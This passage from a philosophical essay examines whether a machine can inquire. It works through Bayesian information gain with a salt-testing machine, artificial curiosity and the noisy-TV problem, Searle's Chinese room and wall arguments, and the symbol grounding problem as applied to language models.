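A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit before it is tossed. If an unknown salt is equally likely to be sodium chloride, potassium chloride, sodium carbonate or potassium carbonate, each has a probability of 0.25 and the entropy is 2 bits. Two yes-or-no answers can identify the salt if each halves the remaining possibilities. Once one salt has a probability of 1, the entropy is zero.

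The machine uses Bayes' rule to update its probabilities as evidence comes in. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) gives the rule for a series of experiments. The machine multiplies the old probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observed result if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. It starts the next experiment with these new probabilities.

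Suppose the machine misreads one flame in ten, whichever salt is burning. It now reads a flame as yellow. The probability of that reading is 0.9 for each sodium salt and 0.1 for each potassium salt. Multiplying by each salt's prior probability of 0.25 gives 0.225, 0.225, 0.025 and 0.025, which add up to 0.5. Dividing by 0.5 gives 0.45 for each sodium salt and 0.05 for each potassium salt. The machine now strongly favours sodium but has not ruled out potassium, and the entropy has fallen from 2 bits to 1.47.

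The machine still has to choose which test to run. Dennis Lindley proposed in 1956 that the value of an experiment lies in the information it is expected to provide. As Filbry and colleagues present his proposal, the expected information gain of a test is the entropy before it minus the average entropy after it, with each possible result weighted by its probability. An equivalent formula, often easier to use, starts with the uncertainty about what the result will be and subtracts the uncertainty about the result that would remain for someone who already knew the salt. That remaining uncertainty is due to chance.

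Besides using the flame, the acid and the water, the machine might leave a little powder in moderately damp air. Potassium carbonate soon absorbs enough moisture to dissolve, while the other three powders stay solid. The machine might also toss a coin.

| Test | Uncertainty about the result (bits) | Part due to chance (bits) | Expected information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flame, error-free | 1 | 0 | 1 |
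| Acid, error-free | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Damp air, error-free | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Flame, wrong 10% of the time | 1 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| Water | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Coin toss | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The figure for damp air is an average over two possible results. A quarter of the time the powder turns wet, which identifies the salt. Three-quarters of the time it stays dry, which leaves three equally likely salts and an entropy of 1.58 bits. The average entropy is 1.19 bits, or 0.81 fewer than at the start. A machine that tests with flame and then acid always needs two tests. If it starts with damp air, it may finish after one test, but it needs 2.25 on average.

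The expected gain of each test changes after each result. After an error-free lilac flame, only the two potassium salts remain, and damp air separates them as well as acid does. If someone has hidden the acid, a machine using this calculation will therefore choose damp air. After a yellow flame, damp air is useless because neither of the remaining salts would turn wet. Without acid, every available test then has an expected gain of zero, although 1 bit of uncertainty remains, so the machine can stop for the reason Falbo's norm allows.

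When the flame test is unreliable, repeating it after one yellow reading is expected to yield only 0.21 bits, while the acid test is expected to yield a full bit. If the powder fizzes in the acid, the probabilities are 0.9 for sodium carbonate and 0.1 for potassium carbonate. Exposing the powder to damp air can then remove the remaining doubt, though it would have been pointless after an error-free yellow flame. If the powder turns wet, the answer changes from sodium carbonate to potassium carbonate. An inquirer needs to revise beliefs in this way, and doing so takes only arithmetic and a way of carrying out the tests.

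Bayes' rule prevents a machine built to reduce its uncertainty from simply assigning a probability of 1 to any salt. That would bring its entropy to zero at once, but the machine would be like the parent who takes a pill to stop worrying about a lost child. The rule also prevents the machine from choosing tests that would, on average, favour a particular answer. Before the unreliable flame test, for example, sodium chloride has a probability of 0.25. The test is equally likely to raise this to 0.45 or lower it to 0.05, so the average is still 0.25. The same holds for every test and every answer.

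Expected information gain is also connected more directly with truth. Suppose that someone scores the machine by the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gives to the salt that is really in the tube. The score starts at −2, and the best possible score is 0. If the machine's assumptions about the tests are right, the expected information gain of a test is exactly the amount by which the score will rise on average. The machine can therefore act in a way that should bring it closer to the truth without already knowing it. This gives a fairly simple mechanical version of Beddor's proposal that inquirers aim at the best possible degrees of confidence, and it seems to be the strongest point in favor of the control view.

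A simple version of the method assigns no value to preparatory steps, which human inquirers take easily. Lighting the burner gives no information about the salt, so its expected information gain is zero, and a machine that looks only one step ahead will never light it. The same is true of Friedman's inquirer putting on her gloves before walking to the library. The remedy is to calculate the gain of whole sequences of acts, but there are so many possible sequences that this soon takes a great deal of computation.

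### Curiosity and the noisy television

The coin toss causes no trouble for the salt machine, because the machine already has a description of the coin in which the result is pure chance. A machine that is still learning how things behave may have no such description. Early designs gave such machines a kind of curiosity by rewarding them for surprise. *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) describes how these designs rewarded an agent whenever its own model of the world predicted badly, on the idea that poor predictions show where there is something to learn.

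Rewarding a learner for surprise fails when its poor predictions come from chance. Such a learner can do no better than toss a coin forever, since every toss carries 1 bit of surprise, even though the learner learns nothing from it. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after an imagined agent that finds a television showing random pictures and never stops watching. The agent is doing what the reward encourages, not mistaking the static for something meaningful, so more computing power would not help.

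Jürgen Schmidhuber, a co-author of *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, had worked on the problem for decades. The fix was to reward learning progress, so the agent earns its reward when its errors decrease, not when it makes them. Suppose a machine practises on labelled samples, predicting the colour of each flame before lighting it. It makes ten mistakes in the first twenty samples, five in the next twenty and none after that. When it predicts coin tosses, it makes about ten mistakes in every twenty, however long it continues. A reward for mistakes soon draws the machine to the coin. If the machine is rewarded for improvement instead, the coin earns it nothing on average, and the flames attract it until it stops getting better at predicting them, when it has a reason to move on to something else.

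Schmidhuber also expressed the idea in terms of compression. A learner that has recorded the first forty values of Babbage's table can replace them with the formula x² + x + 41 once it notices the pattern. Its record becomes much shorter, and the reward is proportional to how fast the record shrinks. After that, the learner can get little more reward from the table. A record of coin tosses never gets shorter in this way, because there is no rule to find.

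Learning progress has its own weaknesses. A short run of lucky guesses looks like improvement, so the machine needs many trials before the figure is reliable. A subject that takes a long time to start making sense looks just like static at first, and a learner of this kind would probably give it up. Expected information gain avoids the second weakness because it is based on what the machine expects to learn, not on its record so far. But calculating it requires a model that can already identify which results are due to chance, and a beginner may not have one.

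Active inference, a theory developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, combines seeking information and pursuing other goals in a single calculation. An agent compares courses of action by how much it expects to learn from each and how well the likely outcomes match the ones it prefers. If it has no preference among outcomes and the results contain no noise, it chooses the most informative action. The theory starts from the idea that living things avoid surprise, which seems to imply that they should sit in a dark room. Its defenders reply that an animal built to expect food and warmth would soon find the dark room very surprising.

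### What the calculation takes as given

Suppose the tube really contains sodium bicarbonate, or baking soda, which was not one of the four candidates. It gives a yellow flame and fizzes in acid. With error-free tests, the machine will wrongly give sodium carbonate a probability of 1, and its entropy will be zero. No further evidence can correct the mistake, because Bayes' rule multiplies the old probability of each hypothesis, and baking soda never had one. A programmer could add a fifth possibility called "something else", but the machine would then need a probability of seeing a yellow flame if the tube contains something else, and there is no good way to choose that number.

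Assumptions about the tests can also mislead the machine. The step-by-step form of Bayes' rule assumes that, for a given salt, the results are independent of one another. With a flame test that errs one time in ten, a first yellow reading raises the probability of sodium from 0.5 to 0.9, and a second raises it to nearly 0.99. But if a trace of sodium has contaminated a potassium salt, the second flame will be yellow for the same reason as the first, and the machine will become more certain without learning anything. Filbry and colleagues point out that mistaken beliefs also affect which experiments the machine chooses later, because it uses those beliefs to calculate the expected gain. In their study, they supply the starting probabilities, because without them there is no uniquely rational conclusion. They found that language models generally break Bayes' rule when they update their beliefs,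 though far less when they can reason at length and run code.

Scientists also begin with a limited list of hypotheses and assumptions that may be false. Becher asked about phlogiston, and nobody would deny that he was inquiring. But he could, at least in principle, have noticed that the whole list was wrong and made a new one. Calculating expected information gain includes no such step. An engineer might add one, for example by having the machine look for new hypotheses whenever all the old ones predict badly, but it would be an addition to the method.

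The question also comes from outside the calculation. If the chemist only wants to know whether the powder is a carbonate, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit instead of 2. The acid test still gains 1 bit, but the error-free flame test now gains nothing, although only the question has changed. Lindley's measure of success is also one choice among several. A chemist who needs to avoid potassium carbonate for safety reasons might prefer the damp air test to the flame test, even though damp air gains less information about which of the four salts is present.

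Artificial curiosity makes the machine less dependent on its designers. Amayuelas and colleagues, who propose five conditions for calling an AI agent curious, distinguish answering given questions from coming up with good ones. Schmidhuber's PowerPlay is designed for the second task and invents its own problems in pursuit of further compression. If it works, the designers no longer have to supply the questions, but they still supply the standard for judging which questions are better. Something similar may be true of people, who did not choose to find certain things interesting.

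A different gap concerns the word "uncertainty". A shuffled pack of cards has a high entropy for a player who doesn't know the order, but the pack is not uncertain about anything. To be uncertain, the salt machine needs states that are about the salts, and the formulas do not provide them. Suppose that one of four equally likely suspects committed a burglary, and a witness who is right nine times out of ten says that it was one of the two tall ones. The probabilities become 0.45, 0.45, 0.05 and 0.05. A computer could reach these numbers through exactly the same steps that the salt machine used for the yellow flame, so the steps alone do not make the salt machine's first number a degree of confidence about sodium chloride. A defender of the control view can reply that the salt machine's numbers change with the flame in front of its sensor, while the other machine's change with what a witness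 says. In that case the connection to the tube makes the numbers about salts, and the defender still has to explain what kind of connection is enough.

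## Searle's view that running a program is not enough

The American philosopher John Searle thought that no connection to the tube would be enough if the machine only ran a program on its numbers. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued against what he called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things and that its program explains how people understand them. He had no objection to weak AI, the use of computers as tools for testing ideas about the mind.

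### The man in the room

Searle's example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, which arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story does not say whether he ate it, but readers know he didn't. Schank's program could answer questions of this kind because it had information about what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters of strong AI said the program therefore understood the stories.

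To test this, Searle imagined doing the program's work himself, locked in a room. He knows no Chinese and might not be able to tell it from Japanese. First he receives a large batch of Chinese writing. Then he receives a second batch, with rules in English for matching its symbols to those in the first. A third batch comes with more English rules, which tell him what symbols to hand back in response. He recognises every symbol by its shape alone. Without his knowledge, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story, the third questions, the symbols he hands back answers, and the English rules the program.

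They also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way. Suppose he becomes so good at following the rules, and the programmers become so good at writing them, that nobody could tell his Chinese answers from a native speaker's. He understands that the English stories are about restaurants, but the Chinese ones are still squiggles to him. He has everything that a computer gets from running the program, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer doesn't understand Chinese by running the program either. The details of Schank's program don't matter, because a person could follow the steps of any program in the same way.

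Some critics answered that understanding comes in degrees. Searle agreed, saying that he understood stories in English, less well in French, even less in German, and not at all in Chinese. But he held that the computer, like his car and his adding machine, understood nothing. He thought it was a metaphor to say that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature, one that comes naturally because tools are extensions of our purposes.

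### Three premises

Ten years later, Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, set out the argument in premises:

1. Programs have only form, because their rules take no account of what the symbols stand for.
2. Minds have contents. Someone's thoughts can be about an election, for example.
3. Form is not the same thing as content, and form by itself is not enough for content.

Running a program is therefore not enough for having a mind. The room supports the third premise because the man can work with the form of Chinese without understanding its content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* distinguishes a narrow conclusion, about what programming a computer can achieve, from a broader one that rejects computational theories of the human mind. Only the narrow conclusion matters for the salt machine.

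Searle denied that running a program could be enough to make a machine think. A computer simulation of a rainstorm leaves nobody wet, and he saw no reason why a simulation of understanding should understand anything. He accepted that a program might match human behaviour, and his thought experiment begins by assuming that one does. He also thought it obvious that some machines think, because brains are machines. In his view, an artificial brain with real neurons would think too, and he left open whether silicon could do the same.

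According to Searle, brains produce minds through their biology. For example, a particular peptide causes certain kinds of thirst by making neurons fire in the hypothalamus. Anything else that produced a mind would need causal powers at least equivalent to a brain's, much as an electric motor needs a petrol engine's power output to drive a car as fast. This part of his view is underdeveloped because it does not identify which powers matter. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland made this point in *Could a Machine Think?* (1990), published in the same issue of *Scientific American*. They observed that a brain also has the power to smell bad when it rots. Just as an aeroplane does not need to lay eggs in order to fly, an artificial mind presumably would not need that power.

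### The system, the robot and the water pipes

Searle collected replies to his Chinese room argument from people working in artificial intelligence. According to the systems reply, the man is only one part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered by imagining that the man memorises the rules and the symbols and does all the work in his head, so that he can leave the room. The whole system is now in him, and he still understands no Chinese.

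A defender of the systems reply can say that the man now has two systems in his head, one for English and one for Chinese. Searle replied that the two are not remotely alike, because the English one knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He added that a stomach also takes something in, processes it and puts something out, so the systems reply would imply that stomachs understand too.

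The comparison with the stomach seems unfair, since a stomach cannot discuss a story. Having the man memorise the rules doesn't settle the matter either, because what is true of a person need not be true of every process inside them. "Squiggle squiggle" describes what the man knows, but if someone asked the memorised system in Chinese what a hamburger is, it would answer that it is something to eat. Searle would call this more output, and he would be right that output alone doesn't prove understanding. I think this part of the exchange is a draw, because neither the man's ignorance nor the system's fluency shows whether the system understands anything.

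The robot reply bears more directly on the salt machine. It puts the computer inside a robot with a camera and limbs, so that it moves about, hammers nails and does something very like seeing. Searle first noted that this reply concedes that thinking takes more than manipulating symbols, since it adds a connection with the outside world. He then imagined himself inside the robot, doing the computer's job. Some of the Chinese symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the robot's arms, but nobody has told him so, and he is still only matching shapes. The argument is convincing about the man, but to conclude that the robot has no thoughts about what is in front of its camera, Searle again has to make the doubtful inference that what the man lacks, the whole system lacks too.

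Another reply is that a program would understand Chinese if it simulated every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagines the man operating a set of water pipes instead, with a connection for each synapse, and opening and closing valves until the Chinese answers come out. He thought neither the man nor the pipes would understand Chinese, because the simulation copies the pattern of the firings but not the brain's power to cause mental states.

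But some simulations do produce the real thing. In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle mentions that he is typing on a machine that simulates an old-fashioned typewriter. He uses the example to show, correctly, that nobody learns how typewriters work by studying word processors, but the words he typed were real words. Whether simulating understanding is more like simulating rain or simulating typing depends on what understanding consists of, which the water-pipe example doesn't establish.

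### Whether form could be enough

The Churchlands agreed with Searle that the room does not understand Chinese, but they rejected his argument. They said it depends almost entirely on the third premise, which Searle was in no position to know is true. The research programme he was attacking rested on the idea that manipulating symbols in the right organised way, with the right inputs and outputs, might produce the same mental states that people have, and he could not refute this idea by assuming it was false.

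Churchland and Churchland constructed a parallel to show how little Searle's room proves. In 1864 James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. They imagined a critic replying with three premises of her own: electricity and magnetism are forces, the essential property of light is luminance, and forces by themselves are not enough for luminance. As proof, she describes a man waving a magnet up and down in a dark room. According to Maxwell's theory he is making electromagnetic waves, but the room stays pitch-black.

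The critic would be wrong. The man is making waves of the right general kind, but he moves the magnet about 10¹⁵ times too slowly, so the waves are far too long and weak to see. The Churchlands argued that the Chinese room may likewise look empty of meaning because people don't yet know what meaning is or what it would take to produce it.

Searle had two answers. The first was that electromagnetic waves have physical effects, which scientists can investigate, while symbols considered purely as symbols have no effects except to trigger the program's next step. The second was that nothing in the Chinese symbols themselves makes them about hamburgers, because they could bear other readings. The man in the room could treat them as chess moves, and someone looking through the window could take them as predictions about the stock market. This second answer does not depend on imagining what it is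 like to be in the room.

The second answer supports the third premise well if the premise is only about form. But somebody could also treat the firing of a person's neurons as moves in a game of chess, and the person would still be thinking about hamburgers. So when a pattern has many possible readings, the system with the pattern may still have content of its own, but something besides the pattern would have to determine that content. Searle proposes the biology of the brain, and others have proposed connections with the world or a history of learning. Daniel Dennett rejects the contrast between people and machines that the argument relies on, because he denies that even people have original intentionality.

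### The wall that runs a word processor

By 1990, Searle had a second argument, which he said he should have seen ten years earlier. In the Chinese room argument, he had assumed that computers run programs. He now doubted that running a program is a fact about a machine's physics. A computer contains voltages, and these are 0s and 1s only because people agree to count one voltage as 0 and another as 1. Engineers could use water in pipes instead, or, in an example from the philosopher Ned Block, an arrangement of cats, mice and cheese. According to Searle, something is a computer because someone assigns symbols to its states, whereas a carburettor is defined by its physical effect.

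Searle concluded from this that, on the standard definition of computation, the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word processor of the time, because some pattern in the movements of the wall's molecules has the same structure as the program. A large enough wall would be running every program there is. Having used the Chinese room to argue that form does not determine content, Searle used the wall to argue that physics does not determine form. If he is right, someone who says that the salt machine is calculating an information gain is describing how people regard the machine.

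The philosopher Hilary Putnam had given a more detailed argument of this kind in 1988, which *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) examines. The argument concerns an ordinary object, such as a rock, from 12:00 to 12:07, and an automaton that only switches between two states, A and B. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, so one can label its states during the first minute A, those during the second B, those during the third A again, and so on. The rock then goes through ABABABA, just as the automaton would. With different labels, it would go through the states of some other automaton.

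Suppose someone labels a wall in this way to match one run of the salt machine. The machine detects a yellow flame, adds acid, detects fizzing and prints "sodium carbonate", and the labels on the wall's successive states record the same steps. If the tube had held potassium chloride, the machine would have detected a lilac flame and no fizzing and printed a different name, but the wall would have gone through the same states. Chalmers (1994), in *On implementing a computation*, requires the causal structure of a physical system to mirror the formal structure of the computation, including the steps the system would have taken in other circumstances. The wall does not have this structure.

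Jack Copeland (1996) gives a similar answer in *What is computation?*, which distinguishes standard from nonstandard ways of treating a thing as a computer. Scheutz (1998), in *Do Walls Compute After All?*, recounts Copeland's objection that someone can label the wall only after recording what a real computer did, so all the computing took place in the real computer. Copeland requires that nobody make up the labels afterwards, and that the labels also give the right results for cases that did not occur.

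These requirements have proved hard to state exactly. Chalmers shows that any object containing a reliable clock and an adjustable dial meets the first version of his requirement for every automaton that receives no input. Adding input helps, but not enough. A device that prints 0 whatever number it receives would count as checking whether each number is prime before printing 0, provided it has a dial and keeps a record of its inputs. Chalmers therefore requires different parts of the computation to correspond to different parts of the machine, with the right effects on one another. Curtis Brown argues that trivial cases still meet this requirement if the system is finite and has no input, and Scheutz argues that Copeland's two requirements are not sufficient. Shagrir, in *Computation, Implementation, Cognition*, raises the further problem that one system may run several computations at the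 same time.

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, falls back on the weaker claim that over a limited time any ordinary object goes through the sequence of states in a given run of a program. As his title indicates, he holds that the steps not taken cannot make the difference. Chalmers mentions a related puzzle from Tim Maudlin, who asked whether blocking a connection that a system isn't using could change what it experiences. It is hard to see how it could. But seeking differs from experience in this respect, because whether someone is looking for an answer depends a great deal on what she would have done if the evidence had been different.

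Searle had expected an answer like Chalmers's. He thought a stricter definition, with real causal relations between the states, could probably stop the wall from running WordStar. But he considered this beside the point, because he held that a state still counts as computational only if someone gives it that role. Similarly, a rock shaped like a chair would not function as a chair until someone used it or regarded it as one. *Searle's Wall* (2013) replies that parallel arguments about motion and meaning lead to conclusions that nobody accepts. Although people may well choose whether to call a pattern a computation, they don't choose whether the salt machine's answer depends on the colour of the flame, which anyone can check by giving it a different powder.

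Chalmers's account also raises a doubt about the first premise of the Chinese room, which Melnyk (1996) attacks for other reasons. A program has only form, but a machine running it has more. For example, the instructions for a flame test have no temperature, but carrying them out takes a hot flame. Searle told the Churchlands that they had to choose between pure form, which has no effects, and the machine's particular material, which strong AI treats as irrelevant. A pattern of causes and effects that many materials could share seems to lie between the two. Nobody in this exchange shows that such a pattern is enough for content, but the man's ignorance of Chinese does not rule it out.

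### From understanding to seeking

Searle's theory of mental states can be used to extend the argument from understanding to seeking. For Searle, a state is the belief that it is raining because of its content, which has conditions of satisfaction and a direction of fit. The conditions of satisfaction are those under which the state succeeds. A belief succeeds if it fits the world, so this one succeeds if it is raining. A desire or an intention has the opposite direction of fit and succeeds if the world comes to fit it. In later work, Searle added that an intention succeeds only if it causes the intended action, so doing the intended thing by accident does not count.

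A search involves both directions of fit. A chemist trying to find out which salt is in a tube succeeds if her efforts lead her to an answer and the answer fits what is in the tube. Coming across the answer by chance would not count, as in Friedman's guest list example.

The man in the Chinese room is also searching for something, namely the shape that the rules specify as the reply. Suppose a misprint in a rule leads him to hand back a Chinese sentence meaning that the customer ate the burned hamburger, which is false. His search has still succeeded, because he applied the rule correctly. If he misreads the faulty rule and happens to hand back a true answer, his search has failed. His search therefore has different conditions of satisfaction from a search for the truth about the hamburger. He may also begin to wonder what the squiggles mean, but the program does not require that inquiry,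 and it is not an inquiry into whether the customer ate the hamburger.

According to Searle, a computer in the man's place would not even be looking for the next symbol. He distinguishes a person who calculates by consciously following rules from a machine that behaves as if it were following them. A nail doesn't work anything out when a hammer drives it into a board, even though people could describe it as using the force of the hammer to work out how far to go.

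According to the systems reply, the man is still not the only candidate. Suppose he sits inside the salt machine. Slips of paper arrive with numbers from a sensor near the flame. Following rules written in English, he multiplies and rescales four other numbers, works out which of several letters has the highest score, and pushes that letter through a slot. The letter C opens a valve that lets acid run onto the powder. He has never heard of the salts or the valve. He is looking for the highest score, and he will find it just as easily if the sensor is broken. But if the chemist puts a different salt in the tube, the numbers change, and so does the name the machine finally prints.

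Someone who holds the control view could agree that nothing in this apparatus understands anything and still say that the apparatus has a goal, as a torpedo does. Searle would presumably call that a metaphor, like the thermostat's perception of the temperature. The control view is more convincing here, because a torpedo turns to follow a ship whether or not anyone describes it as seeking one. But the torpedo can do this without representing the ship as a ship, while a search for the truth also requires content, because an answer about the tube has to be a claim about it that could be false.

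Searle's argument therefore applies fairly well to seeking the truth and less well to having a goal. It also has the same weak points here. If the whole system might understand Chinese even though the man doesn't, the whole salt machine might be seeking an answer even though he isn't.

The machine's connection to the tube also makes the chess example harder to repeat. The man can call the letter C a bishop, but C will still open the acid valve. Searle could reply that this limits only what an outside observer would take the symbols to stand for. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad accepted the Chinese room argument but concluded that symbols need a connection to the world that does not consist of more symbols.

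### Language models and the room

Schank's program relied on knowledge about restaurants that people had put into it. A language model is instead a neural network trained on a vast amount of text, and it can answer questions in Chinese about burned hamburgers and many other subjects. Its answers are much closer to the fluency Searle asked his readers to imagine, but they do not refute him, because his argument assumed that fluency from the start.

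A defender of Searle can apply the argument to language models almost unchanged. A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them many times, and turns the result back into text. A man who knows no Chinese could do the same arithmetic on paper, though it would take him a very long time. Searle had already made this point about the neural networks of 1990, in which many simple units work in parallel, since a machine that takes one step at a time can compute anything that a parallel one can. He also imagined a Chinese gym, a hall full of English speakers who each do part of a network's work. The gym gives correct answers in Chinese, although nobody in it knows the language.

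Churchland and Churchland replied that no neuron in an English speaker's brain understands English either. They also calculated that a fair simulation of a brain, with one person for each neuron and a child for each connection, would need at least 10¹⁴ people, the population of more than 10,000 Earths. If someone did assemble it, they thought the natural assumption would be that it could think. This is the systems reply on a larger scale, and it does little to settle the matter. They also argued that the room doesn't count against neural networks, because such networks don't basically work by applying rules to symbols. This defence is weaker for a language model on an ordinary computer, because the model's arithmetic is itself a program and so falls under the first premise.

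Searle located a computer's apparent intentionality in the minds of the people who program it and those who use it. This fits the Chinese room, where someone who knew Chinese wrote the rules. But as the Churchlands noted, people can train a network to do something they cannot specify, if they have enough examples. The engineers who train a language model may know no Chinese, and a sentence it produces may be new, in which case no author meant anything by it. A defender of Searle can say that the reader supplies all the meaning. A critic can ask why training could not have given the network's states some content of their own, but would then have to explain how it did.

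An AI agent, which is a language model in a loop with tools, is more like Searle's robot. It might order a flame test, read the result and order another test. Searle's answer to the robot reply would apply here too, because the man in the room could do the model's arithmetic without knowing that some of the numbers came from a laboratory. But he could do the same for any agent, good or bad. Suppose two agents see a lilac flame and then find that the acid is missing. One tries damp air instead, and the other prints "potassium carbonate" without further tests. The Chinese room gives no reason to think that either agent's states are about salts, or to prefer the first agent to the second.

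## The view that symbols must be connected to the world

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, compared a program that handles only symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Every string of characters she looks up leads only to more characters. She may make some progress if she already speaks another language, by guessing what people are likely to write about, as codebreakers do with dead languages, but if she has no language yet, she will never learn what the characters mean. According to *Hidden Structure and Function in the Lexicon* (2013), people must therefore learn some words without definitions, probably by seeing and handling things. It examines how many such words would be enough to define all the others.

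The dictionary lacks grounding, which is whatever connects a symbol to the thing it stands for without an outside interpreter. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that Searle was concerned with understanding, while Harnad asked whether a machine's symbols could mean anything apart from how people read them, regardless of whether the machine understands.

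### Sensory copies, detectors and names

Harnad proposed building words from the bottom up, starting with what he called iconic representations. These are inner patterns that preserve the shape of what reaches the senses, much as an image on the retina does. By comparing two of these patterns, a system can judge how alike two animals look. It can't yet tell that one of them is a horse, because no two views of a horse are the same. For that it needs a category detector, which learns from examples to respond to the features that horses share and other animals lack. The system then applies the name "horse" to whatever sets off the detector.

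Once a system has some names of this kind, it can build others from them without further contact with the world. Suppose a girl has detectors and names for horses and stripes. If someone tells her that a zebra is a horse with stripes, she can recognise the first zebra she sees. Similarly, a machine with detectors for a lilac flame and for fizzing could be told that potassium carbonate turns a flame lilac and fizzes in acid, and it could then name its first sample correctly. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) describes the proposal as a collaboration between symbolic AI, which can combine names but does not connect them with objects, and neural networks, which make that connection but are bad at combining names.

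Combining names also helps explain the alchemists' search. A seeker who has words for stones, lead and gold can describe a stone that turns lead into gold and look for it, although nobody has ever seen one. The control view could explain the alchemists' search only by saying they had a state about something that did not exist.

The detectors respond in the same way to potassium bicarbonate, which also turns a flame lilac and fizzes in acid. If the machine calls it potassium carbonate, a chemist will say that the machine has made a mistake, but nothing about the detectors makes that label right for carbonate and wrong for bicarbonate. Coelho Mollo and Millière object more generally that copies and detectors are themselves states inside the system, so linking a word to them only links one representation to another. It does not explain how any of them comes to be about horses. Resemblance does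 not settle what a sensory copy is about either, because a picture of one twin resembles the other twin just as well.

### No meanings in advance

In 2005, Mariarosaria Taddeo and Luciano Floridi reviewed fifteen years of attempts to solve the symbol grounding problem. They required that a solution not rely on any meaning it has not explained, and called this the zero semantical commitment condition. The designer may give a machine senses, memory and computing power, but may not build in states that already mean something, and no one may supply it with meanings from outside.

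A chemist who trains the flame detector on samples she has labelled "sodium" and "potassium" breaks this rule, because her labels bring in categories she already understands. An engineer who wires in a detector for yellow because yellow flames indicate sodium also breaks it, because the meaning comes from the engineer. Taddeo and Floridi examined eight proposals, including Harnad's, and concluded that all of them broke the rule somewhere.

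The condition is reasonable for a theory of how meaning first arises, since a theory that assumes meaning has not explained it. But it seems too strict as a test of whether a machine's states have meaning. Children learn the word "horse" from adults who point at horses and say it, and few people would say that a child's thoughts about horses therefore lack content. So a machine that learned from a chemist's labels may have states that are about salts, even if it doesn't show how meaning first arises.

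### The octopus on the telegraph line

A language model seems to be in the position of the person with the dictionary, since its basic training consists of predicting text. Harnad still thinks so. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), which includes an exchange with ChatGPT, he calls the model a super-dictionary, because it can keep extending a definition until it distinguishes a thing from everything someone might confuse with it. But he holds that the model helps only readers whose own words are already grounded, and he bets that they would need to start with about as many words as they would for an ordinary dictionary.

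In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar point with a story, which Coelho Mollo and Millière retell. Two English speakers are stranded on neighbouring islands and send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Then it cuts the cable and answers both people itself. When it sends the signals for "coconut", it does not know that they have anything to do with coconuts.

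Bender and Koller thought the octopus would eventually give itself away, for example when someone asked how to build a coconut catapult. Language models often give plausible answers to such questions, so Coelho Mollo and Millière assume in their version that the castaways might never detect it. This version predicts no failure. It rests on the intuition that the octopus's messages mean something only to the people who read them, which may or may not be right.

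The symbols inside a language model are vectors, which are long lists of numbers. Training gives similar vectors to words that occur in similar contexts, so the vectors are less arbitrary than the letters of a code. But this does not obviously connect them to anything outside the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five meanings of "grounding".

| Kind of grounding | What it connects a word with | Example for "potassium" |
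|---|---|---|
| Referential | The thing itself | Potassium |
| Sensorimotor | Sensory or motor states in the same system | A sensor's record of a lilac flame |
| Relational | Other words | "Metal", "reactive" |
| Communicative | An understanding that speakers share | Two chemists agree to use the word for the salts as well as the metal |
| Epistemic | Stored information | A database entry |

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because each of the other four kinds connects one representation with another. They imagine brain implants that record everything millions of people see, hear and do, to show that adding senses is not enough. A network trained to predict the next few seconds of these recordings would link the word "football" with the sight of a pitch and the feel of a kick. But it would still be predicting recordings, just as a language model predicts text,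 and it would never have kicked a ball. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that reference is what matters but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

Text carries a lot of information about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick gave language models small grids made of text characters, along with the right direction words for a few of them. The largest model, GPT-3, could then apply directions such as "left" and "north" to new grids, even when the experimenters rotated the whole layout. Evidently it had learned most of what it needed from how the words relate to one another. But many different networks of words and ideas can be equally coherent, so something besides these relations has to determine which parts of the world the model's network is about. Coelho Mollo and Millière look for it in causal connections with the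 world and in the functions that training gives a model's states.

### Words with a history

Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, look for the connection between words and the world in the words' history. They start with ants whose tracks in the sand happen to form the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". The tracks mean nothing unless somebody chooses to read them. But when Luke, a logic student, texts the same sentence to a friend, he says something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel found the proof. Luke saw the sentence in a very short article, has no other information about Peano, and could not tell him apart from Gödel. His word still refers to Peano because he picked it up from a community whose use of the name goes back to Peano.

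The same is true of ordinary nouns. Many people can't tell an elm from a beech, but if one of them points at an elm and says "this is a beech", she is wrong, because her word refers to the trees that experts call beeches. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, with a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets could have had the same beliefs about what they called "water", but they would have been talking about different liquids.

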